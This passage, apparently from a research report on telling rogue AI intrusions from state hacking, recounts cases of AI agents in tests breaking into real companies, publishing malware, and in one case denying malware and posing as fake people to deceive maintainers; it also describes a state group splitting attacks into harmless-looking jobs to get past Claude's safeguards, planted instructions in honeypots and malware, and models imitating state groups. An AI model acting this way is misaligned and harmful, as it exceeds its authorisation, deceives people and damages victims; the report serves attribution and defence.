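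In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, an unreleased research model lost its target because the test machine was set to run for only 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into a company's application using well-known techniques, and stopped when it identified the company as real.

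That retreat was partly luck. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic replayed the model many times from the point of recognition, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. A defender who saw the intruder leave would probably have tried to explain its departure by what it had taken.

The third model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and most email providers required a phone number, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number. It ended up using a disposable email service instead. The package ran on 15 real machines, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms checking new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI's automated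 systems removed the package within an hour, which didn't require identifying who had written it.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed anything.

The first search also missed a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic came across transcripts it had overlooked, and these led it to the intrusion. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

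Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of a simulation, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real after about one in 100 of its actions. Even with access to the model's written reasoning, Anthropic needed weeks to settle on an explanation.

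An outsider would have had even more trouble, because Anthropic really had told the models to hack something. If the company that shared the fictional target's name had obtained the prompt, it would have read an instruction to break into a company with its own name. It would have needed to see the rest of the exercise to realize that the instruction meant a fictional company.

Irregular's exercises led to several other disclosures. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability at another company during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Fortune (2026) reported that the company promised a full retrospective. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of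 a fictional target.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, according to Willison (2026), who collects such cases on a weblog. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and it ended each intrusion after working out that the company was real. Google knew about the intrusions in July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the intrusions had done no harm and did not warrant disclosure.

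One victim was a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents that an Australian minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs.

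OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. It is not publicly known whether the agency had noticed the intruder in June, but its staff spent several days checking that the vulnerability existed, which suggests they had not.

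If Services Australia had found the intrusion in July, it would have seen an unknown foreign intruder in a government health system, with no ransom demand. OpenAI may well not have known yet who the intruder was, and could have denied responsibility as sincerely as in the first days after the Hugging Face break-in.

### RubyGems, where defenders noticed at once

RubyGems is the public registry for software written in the Ruby language. On 11 May 2026 the security firm Mend.io flagged more than 120 malicious packages there, and many more followed the next day. RubyGems closed new registrations for four days. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io and is on the RubyGems security team, called it "a major malicious attack".

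Many of the packages collected pages from the websites of three London councils (Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark). The pages held committee calendars, agendas and officers' contact details, all publicly available. Other packages tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems to steal its users' keys.

Analysts explained this in several ways. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, Mend.io's account of the response, attributes the flood to a single malicious actor trying to overwhelm the registry. It lists reconnaissance, preparation for a later campaign and misdirection as possible reasons for contacting government websites. It concludes from the consistent choice of targets that "someone planned this." Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* describes an attack on the registry's engineers.

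In *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, Edwards (2026) named the activity GemStuffer, as analysts do for a new human intruder. The Hacker News (2026) found the goal unclear because the information was public, but reported a suggestion by Edwards's company, Socket, that the attacker might be using the council websites to demonstrate an ability to target government.

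Within days of the first alert, Mend.io's analysts had inferred from a pattern that someone had planned the activity, and Socket had raised the possibility that it was a message to a government. Mend.io did not name a country, but if the websites had belonged to the Ministry of Defence, it would have been easy to suspect a hostile state.

The true source came out four months later, when Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) traced the packages to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They spoke to RubyGems, but made the link using only what the agents had left in public. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed it as their author. A detection tool classed the samples they tested as entirely AI-written. The activity also closely resembled that of agents OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, which had been leaving one another messages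 on public wikis.

Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing of these clues. It is stronger evidence than the names, because anyone wanting to frame OpenAI could have typed "oai". The names had been public since May, but they meant little until somebody thought to look for an AI developer.

*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the tasks were benign. The evidence fits this fairly well. Somebody had probably given the agents a harmless question about council business, and they used RubyGems as a roundabout way to reach the pages. Kitts and colleagues had no access to the agents' reasoning and say they do not know why the agents chose this method.

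### Alarms on GitHub and at Alibaba

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also caused an incident between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given its agents internet access. Willison reports that AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, mostly by Mythos 5 and a few by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

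In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, apparently because it mistakenly believed the project was part of the challenge. When another user warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account, posing as another person, to vouch for the code, and timed the message to look independent. It also emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names. AISI says the attempts failed, though the agent briefly had access to a sandbox in which a suspicious user had run the code.

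The user who raised the alarm recognised the malware, but there is no sign that this user or either maintainer realised an AI was behind it. The agent was trying to pass as two human programmers, so investigators following those accounts would have been looking for people who did not exist.

Developers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, at first mistook the actions of ROME, an AI agent they were training, for an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network control or a break-in from outside. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report on the model, Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

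The alarms recurred across several training runs. The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with the agent's use of tools. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining. The developers had first considered a human intruder, even though they knew an autonomous agent was running on those servers. They could correct themselves because they had both sets of records.

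### Who recognised the AI, and when

In the table, "not public" means that the disclosures and news reports discussed above leave the question open.

| Intrusion | What the victim noticed | Whom it suspected | Who found the source | Time from intrusion to finding the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Not public | Not public | Anthropic | About seven months |
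| Anthropic: three incidents, from April | Two victims noticed nothing; third not public. PyPI removed a malicious package | No suspicion reported | Anthropic | Up to about three months |
| OpenAI: RubyGems, May | A flood of malicious packages, on the first day | One attacker with a plan | Outside researchers | Four months |
| Google: three companies, May | Not public | Not public | Google | About two months |
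| OpenAI: Medicare portal, June | Not public; probably nothing | Not public | OpenAI | Up to eight weeks, then four more before it told the agency |
| AISI: GitHub project, July | A user spotted malware | Not public | AISI | Under two weeks |
| Meta: unnamed company | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI: website with a fictional target's name | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
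| Alibaba: its own network | Firewall alarms | A configuration fault or an outside intruder | Alibaba's developers | Not public |

In at least five of these intrusions, Anthropic's four and the Australian one, the developer identified the source, apparently before the victim knew it. The same is probably true of Google's three. Outsiders identified the source only in the RubyGems case, and they had the wiki incident to compare it with. No victim has reported identifying a developer's AI without help.

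No victim has publicly accused a state either. That is only limited reassurance, because victims that don't notice an intrusion can't accuse anyone. Only three sets of defenders, including Hugging Face, have published their first explanation of what they saw. All three explanations involved a human attacker, though Alibaba's team also considered a fault. Even if half of all defenders in their position would blame a state, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of these three did.

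### How far the cases generalise

The list is also less varied than it looks, because exercises from a single testing firm account for all of Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's incidents and one of OpenAI's. In Anthropic's and Google's cases, the agents mostly relied on weak passwords, exposed credentials and other basic flaws, so their victims were probably less watchful and easier to enter than a well-guarded government network. The known cases therefore overstate how often an AI's intrusion goes unnoticed. They also understate how often a victim would suspect a state, since a defence ministry watches its network for foreign spies and already has suspects in mind.

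These cases also make identification look more likely than it would generally be, because Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, AISI and Alibaba could all search their own logs. If an AI ran on stolen computers, or for a company that keeps no transcripts, the victim would have to work out the source alone. Even good records help a victim only if the developer searches them properly and discloses what it finds. Anthropic missed one intrusion on its first search, and Google kept quiet about three. Kitts and colleagues say that, before they published, OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its agents.

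Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. An intruder that does not hide is easier to identify, so these incidents may also make AI intruders seem easier to recognize than they are. The AISI agent might have been harder to recognize, because it answered an accusation and invented a witness, as a human attacker might. An analyst who discovered the deception would have had one more reason to suspect a person.

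The largest bias is in how cases are selected. An intrusion enters the table only after somebody traces it to an AI, so every completed investigation there ends with the right answer. If investigators had wrongly blamed a rogue AI's intrusion on a foreign intelligence service and never discovered the mistake, it would still be in their files as that service's work. Similarly, the RubyGems intrusion was recorded for four months as the campaign of an unknown attacker called GemStuffer, and might still be if three researchers had not investigated.

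Some of the missing intrusions must have gone unnoticed. Counting them would lower the share of AI intrusions that victims blame on a state, but an unnoticed intrusion cannot start a dispute between governments. Among the intrusions that defenders notice and investigate, the missing cases would include every one that investigators misattributed and never corrected, so the known cases make investigators look more accurate than they are.

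However, most of these intrusions happened before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026, when few defenders had reason to suspect a runaway AI. Defenders now have reason to consider it. Hugging Face has since posted a note for AI agents in its security file, giving the location of the CyberGym test so that they need not break in to get it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its systems after reports of the wiki agents. It announced in October that it had found activity by OpenAI's agents, including failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, but it had already known which company's agents to look for.

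## Speed, scale and persistence

An intruder that works all night, sends several commands a second and attacks dozens of networks at once does not look human. These features can be good evidence that the intruder is a machine but useless for telling whether anybody sent it, because a government can run the same kind of agent that escapes from a company's test. A state-sponsored group ran a campaign at machine speed ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

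### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

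The operators built their own harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When they typed in a target, the harness divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. The harness recorded progress and combined the results, so it could resume an attack days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened.

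Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most consequential steps: moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords to get further in, and deciding what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving permission. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the person's part took five to twenty minutes.

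At its busiest, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations a second. Anthropic treats this pace as proof that Claude was acting by itself and not just advising someone at a keyboard. That inference is fair because Anthropic can read the requests. A victim would have seen only the traffic aimed at its own network, and an ordinary scanning program can also send many requests a second.

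Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have working passwords when it did not or presenting public information as an important discovery. A victim might have noticed some of these errors as a string of failed logins. Rid and Buchanan's rule of thumb is that frequent errors suggest an amateur, but Anthropic calls this operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated.

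Anthropic blamed China with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but does not publish its grounds. The speed of the attack does not point to China or to any other government. The choice of targets would fit a state, as would signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations, but Anthropic does not say whether it relied on either. It also had the operators' accounts and instructions, which no victim had. Outsiders can follow its argument that a machine did most of the work, but they have to take the attackers' nationality on trust.

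### Machine speed in other hands

Google's security analysts have tracked the same change across many groups. In 2025 they first saw malware query an AI model during a live operation, when a group Google calls FROZENLAKE used a program named PROMPTSTEAL. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a suspected Chinese state-linked group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of the group's tools kept a record of the weaknesses it found and chose on its own which scanner to use next. Another looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real.

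Criminals were moving just as fast. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, assembled a group of agents there and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed their own errors and switched IP addresses without an operator. When Google reported this on 8 September, it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against a real target.

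By 16 November, Google had reported an intrusion in which it believes no person took part at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system used, which Google named exploit_agent. It compares widely used software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

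Google did not name a group or a state. It called the attackers Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, including an instruction in a configuration file to enter the keys for an AI service there and not in a chat. The file is also evidence that a person was in charge, because even if an AI wrote the instruction, it was written for someone to follow. An investigator who has only the victim's logs would not normally find such a file.

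AI agents did nearly all the work in one criminal case, which shows how little may be left for the person in charge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of these affiliates broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let their holder into an account without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

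| Operation | Who directed it | Pace | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Several operations a second at the peak | Chose targets, approved major steps |
| ShinyHunters affiliate, 2026 | Criminals | Tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours | Very little |
| Cloud credential theft, 2026 | Suspected criminal | Thousands of credentials in under six hours | Broke in and set up the agents |
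| exploit_agent, 2026 | Russian-speaking attackers | Not public | None during the intrusion |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody | Control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours | None in the attack |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked exactly, but the rogue agents do not stand out as faster. In another ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An AI's speed depends on the model, the harness and the number of copies running, not on whether a government ordered the intrusion.

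Scale doesn't help identify the attacker either. One person using AI can now do the work of a large team, as the swarm at Hugging Face did. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a single French-speaking hacktivist who used AI to pursue 42 targets connected with European politics and got inside at least 14 of them. The company concludes that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. Investigators therefore have one less reason to blame a state, but this isn't evidence that an AI acted without human direction.

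Evidence that an AI carried out an intrusion should at first lead an analyst to expect a human sponsor. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, while fewer than twenty intrusions by rogue AIs are publicly known. The comparison is rough, since many of the banned users may never have broken into anything and some rogue intrusions must have gone unnoticed. Still, the gap is large enough that speed alone should not lead an analyst to suspect a rogue AI.

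### Working around the clock

Bollinger and colleagues published their study in June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. They combined a review of existing research with their 14 interviews, but only three interviewees assessed timing and other behaviour in detail: a cybersecurity practitioner, a threat-modelling researcher and an AI safety researcher. None could check their expectations against a confirmed rogue attack, so their ratings are informed opinion.

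All three doubted that timing could be a main sign of an autonomous AI. The practitioner recalled that defenders used to recognise automated attacks by the regular gaps between actions. Attackers began to randomise the gaps, and defenders then learned to recognise the randomised gaps too. The threat researcher expected a rogue AI to imitate a human schedule, working in the daytime and stopping at night. The safety researcher said an AI might have nothing to disguise, because an agent without a deadline could work through a long task in ordinary steps.

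Much of this concerns an AI that is trying to avoid detection by people, which METR found OpenAI's agents rarely did. Real cases suggest that a simpler problem is people leaving their AI systems running. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. Their agents kept collecting information and looking for software flaws while the operators were away. Thirteen of the agents gathered material from websites, including US military ones, on a fixed schedule. Working-hours analysis of those thirteen might have found no daily pattern, even though the operators lived in a single time zone.

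The pauses in the 2025 campaign are a more promising sign of human direction. Bollinger and colleagues expected an AI under human direction to have a stop-start rhythm, because someone waits for results before issuing the next command. GTG-1002's operators created similar pauses when they stopped to approve an attack or a theft. A victim's logs might show bursts of fast activity, each followed by a few minutes of silence and then a more serious step. If the serious steps also came only during one country's office hours, that would be decent evidence of a human supervisor.

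The absence of pauses would be much weaker evidence, since exploit_agent needed no approval. Pauses can also have other causes, as the unexplained lull in the Hugging Face attack showed.

Individual actions reveal even less than the timing between them. For example, the experts expected almost no visible difference between how a directed AI and one acting alone would respond to a firewall. This is unsurprising, because even when a person chooses the target, the model chooses the command, and it is likely to choose much the same one whether its goal came from a spy or from a misunderstood test.

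One interviewee, a software engineer, went further and called it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and humans, who increasingly use the same devices and channels. The engineer said defenders should treat both alike, and many already do. The cybersecurity practitioner said that the teams who monitor company networks don't record whether an attack involved AI, because they don't need to know that to stop it. As a result, there is very little data for testing any proposed sign of a rogue AI.

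### Does a rogue AI repair the hole it came through?

Bollinger and colleagues suggest some exceptions, which appear only when an analyst looks at the intrusion as a whole. The most specific is that a rogue AI would probably patch the vulnerability it had used, to keep later intruders out. They write that this has no direct parallel in human behaviour, and they rate it the most valuable of the technical fingerprints they propose collecting. This is a prediction, and they cite no case of an AI doing it.

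Human intruders have for years closed the flaws they used to break in. FireEye's *404 Exploit Not Found* (2020) describes an intruder who broke into Citrix network devices, deleted other attackers' malware and blocked further use of the flaw, while keeping a secret way in. Red Canary's *Patching for persistence* (2025) describes attackers who broke into servers through a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a messaging program, and then installed the official fix. Closing the flaw stops rivals from using it, and a security team that scans for it will find nothing wrong.

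The same reasons can apply to AI systems under human direction. Google found that the people behind exploit_agent had a script that deleted rival attackers' webshells, which are small programs left on a server to let an intruder control it remotely. According to Otto, the script was part of a set of tools for exploring networks and guessing passwords. Deleting a rival's webshell differs from repairing a flaw, but both keep competitors out. A repaired flaw therefore doesn't show that the intruder was an AI or that it was acting without orders.

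Another possible sign of a rogue AI is the absence of traces in online criminal markets, but a state or a well-equipped criminal might leave none either. Human attackers often buy stolen passwords, rent servers that other criminals use or cooperate with other groups, and they leave traces in those markets when they do. An AI that carried out every step itself would not. But AI has also made human attackers more self-sufficient. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that developers had left inside. An intelligence service may never have needed the markets.

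The safety researcher whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed pointed to decisions that make no sense for a human attacker, such as an AI's attempt to submit fabricated research to a public software project. This is a better idea, because a person in charge would presumably have stopped such behaviour. But analysts are good at finding sense in strange behaviour, as they did with the RubyGems packages, and they could explain a mismatch between an intruder's skill and its aim in the same way.

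### Two kinds of persistence

Security specialists normally use "persistence" to mean keeping access to a network, for example by creating hidden accounts, installing back doors and returning after being removed. In everyday language the word also means refusing to give up on a task. An AI intruder may be persistent in this sense and still be gone from the network in three days.

State espionage groups are known for staying in networks for a long time. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes UNC6508, a group with links to China that kept its access to some research networks for more than a year. Spies have a reason to stay, because more valuable files may appear later. An AI agent in a test has a finite task and usually stops when its run ends. A quiet intrusion that lasts a year is therefore evidence for a state over a rogue AI of the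 kind seen so far.

That evidence could weaken. The known rogue intrusions were short partly because defenders or developers cut them off, so they are weak evidence of how long an agent would stay if nobody intervened. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within days after the company repaired the server they had escaped through. An agent with an open-ended task, such as monitoring a subject or keeping a service running, might have as much reason as a spy to keep its access.

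Refusing to give up is the more machine-like kind of persistence. A person gets tired or moves on to an easier victim, while an agent may continue for as long as someone pays for the computing. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face behaved like this, as did the Anthropic model that looked for new targets after losing its own. If an intruder keeps trying new approaches when the effort far exceeds the value of the target, an investigator has some reason to suspect a machine.

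But a state can now get that kind of persistence from AI agents. In 2026 Anthropic described GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware. If one could, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until none could. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions.

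Each time a defender blocked the malware, they would soon have seen a new version. A rogue AI that kept trying to finish its task might produce the same pattern. The Chinese-speaking group in Changsha used a similar loop to develop exploits. Agents edited the code and tested it on copies of the target product until it worked.

Both kinds of persistence can occur in one operation. In the 2025 campaign, Claude did most of the work of getting in, and the group then seems to have handed its access to other teams for a longer stay. If a network first shows a few hours of rapid machine activity, and someone then uses the same access slowly and selectively for months, the change of pace suggests an organisation with a continuing interest. Few victims will see this change, though, because a defender who notices the first stage will normally try to prevent the second.

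### How defenders can tell that an intruder is an AI

Some defenders have tried to provoke a reaction that would reveal an AI. In the best-known attempt, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research connected a decoy server, or honeypot, to the internet and planted instructions in the text it showed to visitors. Ordinary attack software ignores such text, but an AI agent reads it and may obey. A person could also follow the instructions but would normally take longer to read them and type a reply, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times and treated a quick, sensible answer as a sign of an AI.

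In about three months, the server recorded just over 8.1 million attack attempts, and the researchers identified eight potential AI agents, or about one in a million. Nobody knows how many other agents read the planted text and ignored it, so the experiment shows that the method can catch some agents but not what share it misses. The count also predates the spread of AI attacks in 2026 and doesn't show how common they are now.

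Response time has probably become less useful since then. An agent often writes a small program and lets it run, as happened at Hugging Face, so the victim sees the program's timing, not the model's. An agent can also add delays. Bollinger and colleagues mention posts published within a single millisecond as an extreme sign of automation, but conventional software can post that fast too.

Two years after the honeypot experiment, planted text still worked on at least some AI systems. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that criminals had turned the method against defenders by putting extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons into their malware, probably so that AI security scanners would refuse to examine the file. In another case that year, Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking criminal had planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed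 the credentials it held. Neither case involved an intruding agent, and a carefully built harness might filter out such text.

Even without bait, an attacker's code can provide clues that AI was involved. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit, because the script contained long explanatory notes, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. Bollinger and colleagues also suggest collecting the domain names and cloud providers that agents tend to choose, and odd details such as emojis in routine system checks. Such marks can show that an AI wrote the code, but not whether an AI was running the attack, since a person can ask a chatbot for a script and use it by hand.

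Defenders can also look for traffic to inference providers, which Bollinger and colleagues consider one of the most valuable signs. A victim can see this traffic if the intruder runs its harness on the victim's own machines or uses malware that queries a model, as PROMPTSTEAL did. If the harness runs elsewhere, the victim sees only the resulting commands. Some intruders avoid commercial providers altogether. eSecurity Planet reports that Google suspects UNC6508 of installing a downloadable model inside its victims' cloud systems, where the model could run without sending requests to an outside company.

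Defenders could also set their systems to flag anything unusual, but a security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that after years of attempts to detect odd behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". The engineer said that descriptions of known threats, written by people, had worked better. For rogue AIs, those descriptions would have to be based on the few cases that developers have disclosed.

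Unlike the other methods, planted text lets a defender question an intruding agent, for example by using a decoy file to ask what its task is and who assigned it. A truthful answer would bear directly on whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, which measurements of speed cannot settle. But an agent can only report what it has been told or has inferred. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that it was helping with defensive security tests, and Anthropic's own models broke into real companies while taking a security test. The Chinese group's agents and Anthropic's might therefore have given the same answer about what they were doing.

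## Techniques and tools: whose habits an AI reproduces

Analysts will usually compare an intruder's techniques and tools with those of known groups, whether or not they have noticed that it is an AI. If the best match is a Russian or Chinese group, they may attribute the intruder's strange speed and hours to new equipment that group is using. A rogue AI could resemble a known group without any intent to deceive, because it uses the same public tools or repeats methods it learned from published reports, or it could imitate the group on purpose.

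### Resembling a group by accident

Known groups already have much in common. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, compared the 152 groups in a 2024 version of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Only 52 (34 per cent) had a technique that no other group had used. Software was more distinctive, since 73 per cent of the groups had at least one program of their own. Saha and colleagues then added the software flaws each group had exploited and data from Malpedia, a larger catalogue that covers many obscure groups. Of the resulting 807 groups, 64 per cent had no technique, program or exploited flaw that was theirs alone.

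Forty-six of those groups had used Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory. Twenty-six had used Cobalt Strike. People choose such tools because they work, are easy to get and have public instructions, and an AI agent is likely to choose them for the same reasons. Finding Mimikatz on a victim's machine therefore hardly narrows the list of suspects.

A technique that only one group seems to use can also mislead analysts. ATT&CK linked denial of service, or overloading a network until it stops working, only to APT28, a Russian military intelligence unit. Saha and colleagues point out that this attack is common, so the catalogue is probably incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents crashed a server by overusing it. An analyst who mistook a similar accident for an attack would find only APT28 listed for that technique.

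Combinations of techniques are more distinctive. Saha and colleagues scored each pair of groups from 0 (no techniques in common) to 1 (identical lists), and the average was 0.07. *To Change Or To Stick* (2024), a statistical study of which techniques tend to occur together, also found very little overlap between groups. An AI's combination may therefore not closely resemble any group's. But an analyst who looks for the closest match will always find one, and the groups in ATT&CK are mostly state hackers, with some large criminal gangs.

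An AI could also pick up a group's methods from published reports. Security companies describe in detail how groups work, so that defenders can recognise them, and language models learn from public text of this kind. Attack code is also publicly available for nine of the ten software flaws that the most groups have exploited.

Agents also look things up while they work. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents captured 19 of the 27 flags in a commercial hacking exercise. The researchers then discovered that the agents had found other people's solutions online, though nobody had suggested looking for them. The researchers could confirm only 14 of the flags as captured without this help. An agent stuck inside a real network might look up a published account of how a state group got past the same obstacle, and copy the group's method.

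This is weaker evidence that an AI would pick up the habits of one particular group. A habit rare enough to identify a group will appear in few texts, and the AI would need some reason to prefer it to a more common method. An accidental resemblance is more likely to point to several well-documented groups at once.

A rogue AI would deliberately imitate a foreign intelligence service only if it itself wanted investigators to blame someone else, because an AI that does so on a person's instructions is not rogue. The agent in the British government's tests invented human identities, but no developer has reported a rogue agent posing as a state's hackers.

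### One model in five roles

The most direct test of imitation is the *Synthetic APTs* experiment by Balassone and colleagues, published in June 2026. They had one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, play five state-linked groups. Each agent received a description of its group based on the group's ATT&CK page, including its aims, characteristic techniques and example commands. Otherwise, all five had the same general instructions and the same orders on each network.

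The agents attacked two test networks. One imitated a technology company, with about 20 computers and many default passwords. The other imitated a hospital and a government agency, with about 15 computers and stronger internal barriers. Other AI agents defended the networks. The defenders had half an hour to prepare, and the attackers then had about five and a half hours. Each of the five groups attacked each network twice, once against a defender running Opus 4.6 and once against one running a smaller model, alias2-mini, for a total of 20 runs.

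The attackers broke into the company network in all ten runs, taking over between 2 and 12 computers. On the other network, the defences held in all but one run, in which an agent took over two machines after the defender's session had ended. Most agents there got no further than scanning and guessing passwords, so the results on imitation come from the company network.

Balassone and colleagues listed every technique each agent used there and checked how many appeared in the official profile of the group it was playing.

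| Group played | Who is usually said to be behind it | Techniques seen | In the group's profile | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 (Midnight Blizzard) | Russian foreign intelligence | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | Another Russian military intelligence unit | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | North Korea | 38 | 21 | 55% |

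Each row seems to combine two runs, since no single run produced that many techniques. A real investigator would normally have only one intrusion to work with, so their list would be shorter.

Balassone and colleagues conclude from these figures that the imitations could be "plausibly mistaken for the real groups". They add that anyone with access to a suitable model could now stage a false flag. But their experiment measured how many techniques matched, and they did not show the evidence to any analysts to see whom the analysts would blame.

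Much of the evidence would have distinguished the agents from the groups they were playing. None of them used custom malware, encrypted their command-and-control traffic or removed their traces, and none got in by deceiving an employee with an email. One agent playing APT29 did send such emails, without result, but their failure means little because a test network has few or no employees to deceive. The other differences matter more, because analysts often rely on malware and servers to name a group with any confidence.

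The agents were also noisy. APT29 is known for staying hidden in networks for months or years, and the agent playing it was told this. Yet in one run the defender noticed that agent after about two hours because it kept guessing passwords. On the better-defended network, some agents made more than 50,000 guesses. In their earlier study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had told their agent to work slowly and quietly, but it set off thousands of alerts.

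### Where the five roles converged

All the agents began in much the same way, by scanning the network, listing the services on it and guessing passwords. Balassone and colleagues say that this happened in every run, although their table omits scanning from one run. A defender who saw only these first steps could not have told the five groups apart.

The agents also used the same method later on in 8 of the 10 runs on the company network. They took over Velociraptor, the program the defenders used to monitor and manage their computers, and gave commands through it. None of the five groups' profiles includes this. It worked because the program still had its factory password, and the commands looked like ordinary administration to the network's sensors.

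Any competent intruder who found the password might have done the same, and the experiment had no human attackers for comparison, so it doesn't show that this behaviour is distinctive of an AI. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had already seen an agent take over the same program on essentially the same network, without being assigned any group to play. The habit therefore seems to come from the model and the network, whichever group the agent is playing.

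According to Balassone and colleagues, differences between the groups appeared in the later stages. They give three examples:

- for APT28, logging in with a stolen password hash (the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password);
- for APT29, getting a central server to hand over its password records by posing as another server;
- for APT41, capturing passwords as people log in.

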